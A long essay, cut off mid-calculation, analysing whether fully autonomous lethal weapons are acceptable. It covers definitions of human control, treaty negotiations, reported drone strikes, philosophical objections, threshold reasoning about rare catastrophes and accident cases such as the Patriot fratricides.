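# Judging whether fully autonomous lethal weapons are acceptable: unlikely disasters, fear and the choice of a threshold

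## What a fully autonomous weapon is and what is being decided

Once a person activates it, a fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets while no human can supervise it and intervene in time. Diplomats usually call such weapons lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS, and campaigners call them killer robots. An ordinary military drone is not fully autonomous, because a pilot flies it by radio, and neither is a guided missile that somebody has aimed at a particular ship. Supporters expect these weapons to react faster than people, to keep working when an enemy jams the radio, and perhaps to kill fewer bystanders than tired or vengeful soldiers do. Opponents object to letting a machine choose whom to kill and fear a failure that nobody can stop. It is hard to decide whether any army should have such weapons, partly because the worst outcomes are improbable, poorly understood and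 possibly enormous.

### What the person can still do

The most useful way to classify these weapons is by what a person can still do once the weapon is running, rather than by how intelligent the machine is. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a study for the US think tank Center for a New American Security, distinguishes three kinds of human control on this basis.

With a human in the loop, the machine stops and waits for a person to approve each attack. Scharre's real-world example is the American HARM, a missile that homes in on enemy radars. The example fits slightly awkwardly, because the missile needs nothing more from its operator during its flight of about four and a half minutes. A person decides about each target before launch, since the crew has to fire the HARM at a known or likely radar. If one missile goes astray, the crew can decline to fire the next.

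With a human on the loop, the machine attacks unless a supervising person stops it. *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* (Horowitz 2016) describes the close-in weapon systems that defend ships against incoming missiles and planes. Normally an operator picks the target and fires. When too many threats arrive at once, the operator can switch to an automatic mode, in which the computer picks targets and fires until someone uses an override switch. How useful that switch is depends on how quickly the operator must react. Scharre compares it to the steering wheel of a self-driving car in dense highway traffic, where a passenger who can grab the wheel but has not been paying attention has "merely the illusion of control".

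With a human out of the loop, nobody can watch the weapon and correct it in time. One example is the Israeli Harpy, a flying munition that stays up for more than two and a half hours, searches a wide area for radars and dives into one it finds. The people who launch it know roughly where radars may be but not which one it will hit, and they may be unable to recall it. Horowitz calls the Harpy only "arguably" fully autonomous. He adds that it would hit a radar on top of a school as readily as one on a military base, but he does not consider it inherently unpredictable, because it runs no complicated algorithm.

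A weapon can be fully autonomous and quite simple. A thermostat in an empty house is fully autonomous in Scharre's sense. The HARM and the Harpy both hunt radars and could even use the same sensor and targeting software. They differ in how long and how widely they can search, and therefore in whether a person or the machine chooses the particular radar.

### Why states have no agreed definition

The US Department of Defense defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The Congressional Research Service (2026) equates this with "human out of the loop" and notes that international forums have not agreed on a definition. Much of the difficulty is in deciding what "select" and "engage" mean. Horowitz points out that if a homing munition "selects" its target, then autonomous weapons have existed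 since the Second World War.

Governments have argued over such words for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms with excessively cruel or indiscriminate effects. In September 2025 the draft before them covered weapons that "select and engage" a target. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a bulletin from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, lists the word "identify" among that week's main disputes. Each verb adds a condition that a weapon must meet before the text covers it. A machine that receives an already identified object from a human analyst might be covered by a definition with two verbs but not by one with three. By December the experts' draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), included all three verbs. Under that draft, a weapon still counts if a human set the parameters of its targets or if an army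 can use it without killing anyone.

In September 2026 the 128 states in the treaty agreed on a text. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) described the result as the basic elements for defining these weapons, which is less than a definition. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the closing session, the chair called the key paragraph a "working characterization", and Türkiye said for the record that it regarded the paragraph as descriptive and without prejudice to later understandings.

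The chair also recorded how to read it. A system is judged by what it is capable of, whatever its designers built it for. If officers pick out a particular enemy formation, they have chosen the target themselves, but if they pick a class of objects and leave the machine to find members of it, the machine has chosen the target. On that reading the HARM would probably stay outside the text and the Harpy would fall within it. A ship's gun with an automatic mode would seem to fall within it too, whether or not it has an override switch. Agreement is difficult because a wide definition includes guns that, as Horowitz says, countries have used for decades without opposition, while a narrow one covers very few existing weapons.

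The narrow definition is more useful for thinking about unlikely disasters because the ship's gun and the Harpy differ in whether anyone can stop them when something goes wrong. "Fully autonomous" therefore refers only to weapons with the human out of the loop, meaning that no one can stop them in time. If the machine fires faster than any person can react, a supervisor with a switch is out of the loop, even if officially in control.

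### Two invented cases

Two invented cases help to keep the argument concrete. All their numbers are illustrations.

In Case A, a navy releases ten anti-radar munitions over a bounded stretch of open sea. They resemble the Harpy, and each can strike only once. In Case B, an army sends a swarm of 1,000 small drones into a town to kill armed people, and nobody can recall them for thirty minutes.

Both cases meet the definition but have little else in common. The munitions in Case A search for one kind of radio emission, and their most likely mistake is to hit the wrong ship, such as a friendly frigate or a merchant vessel whose radar resembles the enemy's. The drones in Case B search for people with weapons, and correctly identifying an armed person does not settle whether he is a lawful target. He may be a policeman or a shopkeeper guarding his door. He may also be a soldier about to surrender,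 whom a human opponent might spare, as Horowitz notes.

In 2016, Scharre thought armed forces could already use autonomous weapons lawfully in a few situations, where the targets were military vehicles, no civilians were present, and commanders tightly limited the time and area in which the weapons operated. Case A is close to this. Case B has a time limit, but the weapon operates among civilians and targets people. Anyone who finds Case A tolerable and Case B abhorrent has reason to doubt that all autonomous weapons should be judged alike.

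### Risk, tail risk and deep uncertainty

In everyday speech "risk" often means just the likelihood of something bad. Scharre uses the engineer's sense, which has two parts. One is the probability that, in a given environment, the system behaves in a way its operator did not intend. The other is the consequence, meaning the harm it could do before somebody corrects it or it stops by itself (its damage potential). The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply each possible harm by its probability and add up the results:

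expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃ + …

Here each *p* is the probability of an outcome and each *h* is the harm it would do, for instance in deaths. Suppose there are two hazards, unrelated to either case. One has a one in ten chance of killing ten people, and the other has a one in 10,000 chance of killing 10,000 people. Both have an expected harm of one death, but hardly anybody would feel the same about them.

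The second hazard consists entirely of tail risk, the small chance of an outcome far worse than the usual one. Usually nothing happens, so people who live with the hazard learn very little about the rare outcome. The expected harm also depends heavily on the estimated chance of that outcome, which is the hardest figure to check. If the true chance is one in 1,000, the expected harm is ten deaths instead of one.

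Some risks can be measured. An army can fire several hundred rocket motors under realistic conditions, count the duds and state a failure rate with some confidence. Under deep uncertainty, nobody can give a well-founded probability, because the event has never happened or because nobody has thought of how it would happen. Scharre describes eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down as they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The air force nearly lost the aircraft. Testing had not revealed what the software would do at the date line, so any probability an engineer gave for that failure beforehand would have been a guess.

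Complex machines may behave as expected under most conditions, and Scharre calls it a common misunderstanding to think they are simply unpredictable. But nobody can verify their behaviour under all conditions, so the operators do not know the limits of safe operation. Behaviour is easier to measure in Case A, which involves one type of target, a simple search and a limited area of sea. It is harder to measure in Case B, where a thousand machines operate among people who move, hide and may be trying to fool the sensors. The difference is one of degree, since an enemy at sea can send false signals too.

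### The threshold question and two kinds of objection

The threshold question is whether anyone may use a technology at all. The questions of regulation that follow are over how large an area it may be used, for how long, against what, and on whose authority. The two overlap, because a weapon might be acceptable only under strict conditions. The clearest definition is that a weapon fails at the threshold if no enforceable set of conditions would make its use acceptable. Case A has some of its conditions built in, which is a large part of its appeal.

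The United Nations has been working with both questions at once. According to UNIDIR (2026), its disarmament research institute, the Secretary-General has called for a prohibition on lethal autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war. Under this two-tier approach, he wants states to regulate all the others. As worded, the prohibition covers only weapons that meet both conditions. The munitions in Case A are under nobody's control after release, but a navy could plausibly use them lawfully, so they might fall outside it.

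Objections to these weapons also come in two kinds. An objection is contingent if it would disappear if the weapon worked perfectly, since better technology could remove it, and non-contingent if it would remain. For example, "The drone cannot tell a rifle from a stick" is contingent, while "No machine should decide that a person dies" is non-contingent. Horowitz comes close to this distinction with the two questions he sees beneath the whole debate: whether autonomous weapons would be more or less effective than others, and whether their nature raises moral considerations for or against them.

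Tail risk is hard to classify as either a contingent objection or one of principle. Strictly, it is contingent, since a perfect weapon would have no disastrous failures. But Scharre argues that design and testing can reduce the risk of accidents in complex systems and never eliminate it. If he is right, better engineering will never fully remove the objection, and somebody has to judge how large the remaining risk is and whether to accept it.

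### How far this has reached the battlefield

Armies already have weapons that can choose their own targets, such as the Harpy. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report in The Express Tribune, says that countries are both developing and using such weapons. It is much harder to establish that a machine alone chose the target in a particular attack because, as the Turkish outlet Anews observes, public information does not always show how far humans were involved.

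The best-documented case is a Russian drone strike in July 2026 that killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) cites a New York Times report that experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted with no human in the loop. The evidence, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, is that wreckage from this and other strikes in the region contained small Nvidia computers but no communication antennas. Investigators concluded that operators had sent the drone towards the general area and that it then picked its own target, most likely some propane tanks of a kind it had been trained to recognise.

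A drone without an antenna cannot have received human approval during its flight, so this claim is much better supported than a rumour. The missing antenna does not by itself rule out that someone loaded a picture of that petrol station before launch, in which case a human chose the target. The finding also relies on Ukrainian commanders and on the experts and investigators who examined the debris, so it comes largely from one side of the war and has not been independently confirmed.

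A Ukrainian claim is weaker. In June 2026 the drone-maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a single test two years earlier. Crooks and Liars' *Ukraine Reveals Fully-Autonomous Drones Have Killed Their First Russians* (2026), a blog post, quotes the account at length. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to the front and then switched to a "Terminator mode", with no video and no radio link. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Nobody watched the attacks. UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових*, a Ukrainian news agency's summary of an Ars Technica article, reports that piloted drones later found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the testers inferred that the quadcopters had killed them. The soldiers could have died from other causes on an active front, and Kokhanovskyy, who sells drones,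 has a commercial interest in the claim. He also says that Ukraine never used the system more widely, and a Ukrainian commander in the same article says that his own pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people take the key decisions.

### The order of the judgement

Non-contingent objections come first, because if one of them succeeds, no estimates are needed. If none settles the matter, the next step is to list what could go badly wrong, and to ask how removing the human changes the size of the harm and what anyone can know about the chances. Fear can distort the public's estimates and overconfidence can distort experts', so we need to correct for both before comparing the weapon with human soldiers and with not using it at all. Only after that comparison can we sensibly choose a rule for deciding about unlikely disasters, settle who bears the burden of proof, and turn the answer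 into policy for weapons as different as those in Case A and Case B.

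## Objections that hold whatever the odds

Someone who believes that a machine must never choose whom to kill can object to autonomous weapons without knowing how often they make mistakes. Philosophers and lawyers have offered four main objections of this kind, though some turn out to depend on facts about the weapon. Most are hard to apply to Case A (the anti-radar munitions at sea), even if they fit Case B (the drone swarm in a town) well.

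### Who answers for the deaths

The best known of the four is the responsibility gap. In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft run by a sophisticated artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the machine had reasons of a sort, perhaps a calculation that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but it is unclear whom a court should try when the machine made the decision.

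Sparrow's argument has two premises. The first is that a war can be just only if we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise, he says, we treat our enemies like vermin. Their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why, and the rule against attacking civilians makes sense only if somebody can obey it or break it. The second premise is that when a truly autonomous weapon kills, we cannot justly hold anyone responsible. The engineers built it to make its own choices, the commander could not predict those choices, and the machine itself cannot bear blame. Sparrow concludes that using the weapon is wrong.

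The second premise requires a machine that is somewhere between a simple tool and a full moral agent. If the weapon is a simple tool, we can blame the people who use it, and if it is a full moral agent, we can blame the weapon. Sparrow has in mind machines that are too independent for us to blame their makers, but too unlike us to be blamed themselves.

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, denies that autonomous weapons are in that area. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argues that the weapons carry out targeting rules that people have given them, and that those people answer for what they intended, knew or recklessly ignored. If a weapon mistakes police uniforms for army uniforms and kills a group of policemen, the officer who launched it may not have known that it could not tell the two apart, but the programmer who tested it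 may have known. If so, a court can convict the programmer.

Command responsibility does less to close whatever gap is left than many people expect. Under this legal doctrine, a commander answers for crimes by subordinates that he should have prevented or punished. As Heller concedes, it applies only if a human subordinate has committed a crime, and no human has committed one when a weapon does something that nobody intended or foresaw. The doctrine is more useful when programmers, officers and manufacturers all blame one another. In the case of Naser Orić, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that prosecutors need not name the culprit if they show that he belonged to a group under the commander's control.

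So a gap in accountability remains for unforeseen failures, but Heller answers that human soldiers leave the same gap. A soldier who kills a small child because he honestly mistakes a stuffed animal for a grenade has committed no war crime either. Horowitz gives a real example involving a weapon that was not fully autonomous. In 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down allied aircraft, and nobody was personally accountable for the malfunction.

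Sparrow anticipated something like this. He accepts that any war will have accidents for which nobody is to blame, and he condemns only weapons whose nature makes it "typically" impossible to hold anyone responsible, such as anti-personnel mines. This exception makes his argument much more plausible, but it also makes it depend on how often nobody can be held responsible. A weapon passes Sparrow's test if somebody is usually responsible for its killings and only its rare failures have no culprit, so applying the test requires finding out how often each happens.

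Other critics would close the responsibility gap by assigning responsibility to people. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, would share it across the military chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a "blank check", by which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the machines do. A defence minister could sign one, which would give the victims' relatives somebody to confront. It is less clear that the minister would deserve the blame, and Sparrow's first premise requires that we hold the person responsible *justly*. Horowitz similarly worries about punishing a commander for a malfunction that was not the commander's fault, though he adds that the threat of punishment would make commanders careful about when they used such weapons.

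The argument barely applies to Case A. Sparrow says that "fire and forget" weapons, which have limited freedom in pursuing a target, raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. The munitions in Case A have somewhat more freedom because they search for their targets. But an officer chose the stretch of water, the time and the kind of radar, so if a merchant ship sinks, investigators know to question that officer first.

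Case B does not produce much of a gap either. Anyone who sends 1,000 drones into a town to kill armed people knows that policemen and some shopkeepers carry guns. If the drones kill them, the commander has at least been reckless. The gap is widest for improbable disasters, in which a carefully tested weapon fails in a way nobody had imagined, like the fighter computers that shut down at the date line. The gap makes such disasters worse, because victims have nobody to hold to account, but we should still estimate how likely they are.

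### Delegating the decision to kill

The philosopher of technology Peter Asaro has a more basic objection, which would remain even if there were always a culprit. Horowitz quotes his claim that "justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes". Applied to war, the reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Killing somebody is legitimate only if it is not arbitrary.
2. To avoid being arbitrary, a person with enough training, information and time must weigh that life against the military purpose.
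3. An officer may pass this duty to another person, who can take it on and whom the officer must supervise.
4. A machine cannot take on a duty.
5. So nobody may hand the decision to a machine, even one that makes fewer mistakes than any soldier.

This objection compares the decision to kill with a court's verdict. Even if a program could reproduce the verdicts of the best judges, a defendant would lose something if it replaced them, because no person would have heard his case and asked whether the rule really fitted it. On this view, software that recognises targets better than soldiers do should advise them rather than replace them, however accurate it is. The objection also applies to a tired conscript who approves one target a second from a list on a screen, because he is officially in the loop but has no time to consider each case.

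Heller replies that the machine does not decide anything. It runs a rule, for example to fire whenever a camera image matches a database with a probability of more than 95 percent. The people who chose the rule and launched the weapon decided to kill. This is a fair answer to anyone who talks of machines "deciding" who dies, but the objection can be made without that word, by saying that nobody considered *this* person before he died.

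Heller also answers the restated objection directly, arguing that armed forces have long killed people whom nobody considered individually. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range when a helicopter drops it on a sonar contact. During the Cold War, the CAPTOR mine distinguished Soviet submarines from friendly ones by their sound and released a torpedo automatically. Soldiers also shoot at places where they merely suspect an enemy, to make him move or fire back. If every killing requires individual consideration, all these practices are wrong.

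An opponent of autonomous weapons can accept that conclusion and condemn the torpedo as well. This is consistent, but it would prohibit much ordinary warfare, and few of the governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons would go that far. It seems better to ask how much there is to consider in each case. The laws of war let an army attack a soldier without a hearing, even while he sleeps, because he wears the enemy's uniform. Civilians, however, lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. To establish that, somebody has to judge whether a man's act was likely to do military harm, whether it would do so directly, and whether he acted in support of one side. The comparison with a court is therefore much stronger for a man standing in front of his shop with a rifle than for a warship.

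Case A therefore passes on all but the strictest reading. Its munitions are similar to torpedoes. The officer has decided to destroy enemy radars in this area, and if he has good reason to think that no neutral ships are there, he has little left to weigh about any particular ship. On the strictest reading, a person must consider the lives at stake in every use of force. Case A then fails, because a ship's radar has sailors around it and nobody considered that particular ship. Case B fails on either reading, because each armed person in the town requires a judgement that nobody will make.

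### Dignity

The argument from human dignity concerns what the victim is owed. Heller distinguishes two versions, one about the killer's attitude and one about the victim's experience. For the first, he quotes Christof Heyns, a former United Nations expert on unlawful killings, who wrote that letting a machine determine whether to use force against someone may amount to treating him as "an object eligible for mechanized targeting". This version rests on the premises that every human being, including an enemy, has a worth that forbids us to treat him as a mere thing, and that we treat him as one if we kill him by a process in which nothing recognises him as human. On the second version, being killed by a machine is worse for the victim than being killed by a person.

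The second version is weak. As Heller points out, somebody under a falling missile cannot tell whether a person or a program aimed it. Even if he could, it is not obvious which he should prefer. A human killer who could take pity but refuses to may add to the victim's anguish, and a machine has no racial hatred. Horowitz asks why an instant death from a machine's bullet should be worse than being set on fire by a person. He suspects that the dignity argument romanticises war, citing the nearly 60,000 casualties the British army suffered on the first day of the Somme.

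One problem is that "dignity" is vague. It can refer to what the victim feels, what the killer thinks, or a standing that people have regardless of what anyone feels or thinks. These senses can support different conclusions about the same case, so an appeal to dignity settles little until somebody says which one is meant.

Heller argues against the version about attitudes by pointing to how soldiers actually behave. Most soldiers in a firefight want to survive and have no time to think about the value of the life they are taking. Bomber crews at 25,000 feet never see the people below, and one drone pilot compared killing people to squashing an ant. In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, the military ethicist Nathan Wood cites a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General on troops in Iraq, in which only 47 percent of the soldiers and 38 percent of the marines thought that troops should treat non-combatants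 with dignity and respect.

These facts are uncomfortable, but they count against only part of the argument. People can have a duty and fail to meet it. We can reproach a contemptuous soldier and train the next one better, but doing so makes sense only if soldiers owe their enemies some respect.

The comparison with accepted weapons is a stronger challenge to the claim that autonomous weapons are evil in themselves. Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect* (2016), admits that the theoretical case for this claim is weaker than critics have sometimes suggested, though he thinks it strong enough to support a prohibition. As Heller notes, he also grants that we might equally well see a robot as a tool with which one person tries to kill another, even if that other is nobody in particular. A reply, *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), argues that the difference in respect between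 these weapons and widely accepted ones is illusory. If the robot is a tool, any respect or contempt must come from the officer who sends it, as with artillery.

That officer's attitude can still differ a great deal between the two cases. In Case A the software sorts radio signals. Sailors may die, as they do when any warship is hit, but nobody has reduced them to a pattern for a machine to match. Horowitz likewise thinks that such munitions raise few questions of dignity beyond those raised by existing weapons, and that the questions become more serious in cities. In Case B the army has decided that the outline of a person with a gun is reason enough to kill that person, which is very close to what Heyns describes.

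However, the same complaint applies to "signature strikes", in which remote pilots kill men they cannot identify because the men fit a pattern associated with terrorism. These strikes have a human in the loop. If the dignity argument is sound, killing people by profile is wrong whether a human or a machine does the matching. The argument applies to Case B and may well be right, but it is an objection to a way of choosing targets rather than to autonomy as such.

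### The argument from necessity

For the sake of argument, Wood grants nearly everything that supporters claim. He supposes that the machine aims better and processes information faster than any human, and that it can move closer and take its time because losing it costs only money. He then invokes the principle of necessity, which permits only as much harm as a military purpose requires. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions likewise prohibits weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". To win a battle, an army has to put enemy soldiers out of action, but it does not have to kill them. A machine as good as its supporters say could shoot them in the legs. If so, designing it to kill adds deaths that no military purpose requires, which both morality and law forbid. Wood welcomes autonomous weapons that are designed not to kill.

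Unlike most objections to a weapon, the objection from necessity gets stronger as the weapon improves. It counts as non-contingent because it applies with full force to a perfect machine, but it may not apply to a mediocre one, so someone still has to find out how good the machines are. Wood accepts that necessity would not rule out lethal machines if they fought better than disabling ones, although he thinks states would first have to show that they do.

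One reply is that the laws of war let soldiers kill enemy combatants simply because they are combatants. Wood answers that those rules govern fighters, while he is concerned with the rules for weapons, such as the 1868 declaration against exploding bullets, which condemned them for making death inevitable when a wound would have been enough. The analogy is imperfect because an exploding bullet does terrible damage wherever it hits, whereas a robot with an ordinary rifle is more lethal only because of where it aims. Choosing where to aim looks more like a fighter's decision than a property of the weapon. Wood would say that in a robot, aim is part of the design, but it is hard to say how a court would see it.

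Another difficulty is that many such weapons fire missiles, which cannot inflict only minor wounds. Wood suggests that the machine could request a human's permission whenever it predicts that its attack will kill. Since battle may be too fast for that, he allows the human to give blanket permission for whatever force the machine calculates to be appropriate. But blanket permission would cover attacks that the human never sees. He seems to give up much of what he had gained, because such permission is hard to distinguish from the order that launches a fully autonomous weapon.

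In Case A the munition targets a radar on a ship, so it cannot be aimed to disable people instead of killing them. Necessity requires only that the warhead be no larger than the job needs. The requirement is harder to meet in Case B. If the army's drones can reliably pick out a gunman in a crowd, the army has to explain why they must kill him instead of disabling him. If they cannot, it faces the more familiar objection that they will kill the wrong people.

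### When enough is at stake

These arguments therefore don't apply to a weapon that targets only radars over open sea, except for the demand that a person consider every use of force. At least two of them have considerable weight in Case B, where the remaining question is how firm a prohibition they support.

An absolute prohibition forbids an act whatever the consequences. Heller quotes a report in which Daniele Amoroso and colleagues argue that respect for human dignity gives a reason to forbid autonomous weapons, and that no foreseeable improvement in the weapons' performance could override this reason. Anyone who agrees can reject Case B without asking how often the drones would fail or how many people they might save.

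The alternative is threshold deontology. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong in themselves, not just because of their results. Threshold deontologists agree but think the prohibition on such acts gives way when enough is at stake. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, whom Heller also quotes, object to autonomous weapons because a machine cannot kill for the right reasons. But they say that if such weapons could be expected to cut civilian deaths in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000, this might very well override the objection.

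Heller thinks nobody can rebut absolutists, because people either accept their premises or do not. That is a little too pessimistic, since comparing autonomous weapons with torpedoes and artillery shows absolutists what else they would have to condemn. Absolutists also have to keep the prohibition even if human soldiers would certainly kill more civilians than the machine. Most people find that hard to accept when the numbers are large, so most are probably threshold deontologists about killing.

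Even an absolutist cannot avoid probabilities entirely. A drone with a human supervisor might have a one percent chance of losing its radio link in flight, which would leave the supervisor unable to intervene. If any such chance is enough to forbid the launch, the absolutist must also forbid a great many supervised weapons. If it is not, the absolutist has to say how large a chance is acceptable. This problem does not arise in Case B, where nobody can intervene for thirty minutes by design.

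The threshold deontologist has to decide how much is enough. One simple rule would be:

use is permissible only if L ≥ T

Here *L* is the number of lives that using the weapon would save compared with the best alternative, and *T* is the threshold *L* must reach before the weapon may be used. If *T* is one, there is hardly a prohibition, and if it is a million, the prohibition is absolute for practical purposes. There seems to be no reason to choose any particular number in between. If *T* is 30, the army must stand by while 29 people die but may act if a thirtieth is in danger with them, so the 29 would have reason to hope that someone else is endangered too.

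Defenders can reply that a boundary may be vague and still be real. No particular minute turns evening into night, but midnight is certainly night. In the same way, saving one life may clearly be too few and 9,000 clearly enough, with an uncertain zone in between. This reply works better as theory than as an instruction to officers, who need to know what to do inside the uncertain zone. Another problem is that the person choosing the threshold will often be the one who wants to use the weapon. It would be sensible to set a high threshold well in advance. The exact figure would still be somewhat arbitrary, like the minimum age for driving, but there are good reasons to have one.

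Even a perfectly precise threshold would not tell us whether a weapon meets it. Suppose that a militia has started killing residents of the town in Case B and that only the swarm can get there in time. All the figures that follow are invented. The threshold is 30 lives. The swarm has a 40 percent chance of saving 90 residents and a 3 percent chance of failing so badly that it kills 250 who would otherwise have lived. In all other outcomes it makes no difference to the number of deaths. On average, the lives saved are

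0.40 × 90 − 0.03 × 250 = 36 − 7.5 = 28.5

This is below the threshold, so the army may not send the swarm. If the chance of the terrible failure is 2 percent instead of 3, the average becomes 36 − 5 = 31, and the army may send it. The moral principle and the threshold are the same in both calculations. Using the average is itself a choice. Someone stricter could require that the swarm be more likely than not to save 30 people, and it would fail that test in both cases. But anyone who uses the average has to know whether the chance of the terrible failure is 2 percent or 3, and this kind of attack has no track record.

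## What could go badly wrong, and how removing the human changes its size

Whether the army could send the swarm to save the town depended on the chance of a terrible failure, and the calculation used an assumed death toll of 250 for such a failure. The actual size of a failure depends on what the weapon does, how many copies are running, and how soon somebody can stop them.

### How much harm a failing weapon can do

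Scharre traces a weapon's damage potential (the harm it can do before somebody stops it) to two main causes. One is the hazard of its task. A weapon that drops 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one armed with a taser, and a weapon that targets people endangers civilians more than one that targets radars. The other is the time between the start of the failure and its correction. The harm a weapon can do in that time depends on how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel.

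Scharre gives no formula, but a rough one covers most of this:

damage potential = h × (r × t or m, whichever is smaller)

Here *h* is the harm done by one wrongful attack, *r* is the number of attacks per minute, *t* is the number of minutes until somebody intervenes, and *m* is the number of shots available. In Case B (the drone swarm in a town), if each drone kills one person and the swarm spreads its 1,000 attacks evenly over thirty minutes, it makes about 33 attacks a minute. If every attack is wrongful, 1,000 people die, but only about 100 would die if the army could recall the swarm after three minutes. In Case A (the anti-radar munitions at sea), *m* is only ten, so the harm stops growing once all ten have struck. The formula leaves out geography, which matters because a munition that searches more sea is more likely to come across the wrong ship.

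If its software mistakes friendly radars for hostile ones, a Harpy hits one wrong target at most, because it destroys itself in the attack. Scharre imagines a reusable drone with the same software and several missiles, which could stay up for 8 to 24 hours, roam for thousands of miles and hit wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. If the drone had to radio each target to a person for approval, the fault might waste one missile before that person stopped approving attacks. Removing the person wouldn't make the software more likely to misread a radar, but it would let the mistake go on much longer.

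This assumes the person is still in contact. Designers have to decide what a supervised weapon does when it loses its radio link. It can "fail safe", attacking only targets somebody has already approved, or "fail deadly", choosing new ones itself. If a swarm is designed to fail deadly, an enemy can make it fully autonomous by jamming its radio.

### Accidents with no single cause

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory to explain disasters in well-run, carefully designed systems. A system is complex, in his sense, if its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody foresaw. It is tightly coupled if one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to step in. Perrow argued that systems with both properties will have serious accidents sooner or later, however good their operators are. He called such accidents normal, even though they may be rare, because they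 come from the way the system is built.

His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. As Scharre retells it, a leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. The emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened and stuck, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the stuck one. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost a billion dollars. Each fault was ordinary, and engineers could have prevented any of them if they had known which ones would combine.

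The best-documented military case is the Patriot, an American system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) sets out how many things had gone wrong:

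- The Patriot's software was looking for missiles that home in on radars. Its criteria covered models from all over the world and were so broad that a descending jet met them.
- The Tornado's identification system, which should have answered the battery's electronic query, had a fault, probably a power failure, and the cockpit gave no warning of it.
- The battery did not have the codes for a simpler identification system that all coalition aircraft used.
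- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.
- The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame".

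Commanders responded with an extra safeguard, which contributed to the next accident. Hawley (2017), an army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* that commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing would fire until somebody took a second look. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of an incoming ballistic missile. The officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But in automatic mode, a ready launcher fires at once. The missile killed the pilot of a nearby American F-18, which it had probably found while searching for the target that did not exist.

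According to UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), safeguards often backfire because each one adds a part that can interact with the rest of the system, and each one may encourage operators to take more risks.

Neither Patriot battery was fully autonomous, since a person approved the shot in the first accident and a person unwittingly released it in the second. The accidents are therefore good evidence that involving people does not prevent mistakes. SpaceNews reported that a Pentagon panel thought the systems had too much autonomy and that troops should have played a greater role in choosing targets. Hawley is less hopeful about that remedy because he thinks people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

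People eventually stopped the failures. After a Patriot shot down the F-18, the Air Force forbade Patriot batteries to fire without its specific permission, even to defend themselves. By then, two of the system's 11 engagements in the war had hit friendly aircraft, and three people had died. Scharre argues that a Patriot with nobody able to halt it could have shot down many more. This is plausible for the faults behind the Tornado's loss, which could easily have recurred, but he accepts that the F-18's circumstances were probably too rare to repeat. The correction also took two accidents and more than a week, so it would not have helped much against a weapon that could do all its damage in thirty minutes.

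Some researchers think Perrow is too pessimistic. UNIDIR contrasts his view with high reliability theory, according to which organisations can run dangerous technology very safely through training, discipline and constant attention to possible failures. Aircraft carrier crews and air traffic controllers, for example, have far fewer accidents than one might expect. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that a system without accidents has not been running for long enough. But high reliability depends on people noticing small problems before they grow, and nobody can do that with a weapon that is out of contact. UNIDIR adds that armies have other aims that compete with safety. For example, a commander planning a surprise attack may choose to keep radio silence even if that means being unable to switch off a malfunctioning drone.

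### One fault in a thousand drones

The Patriot accidents each destroyed one aircraft. A much worse accident would generally require many weapons to fail together, so the risk depends heavily on whether their errors are connected. The figures for Case B below are all invented.

To begin with, let each of the 1,000 drones have a 1 percent chance of killing one person it should not, and let the errors be independent, so that one drone's mistake makes no other drone's mistake more likely. One has a dirty lens, for instance, and another sees a man through smoke. The expected number of wrongful deaths is

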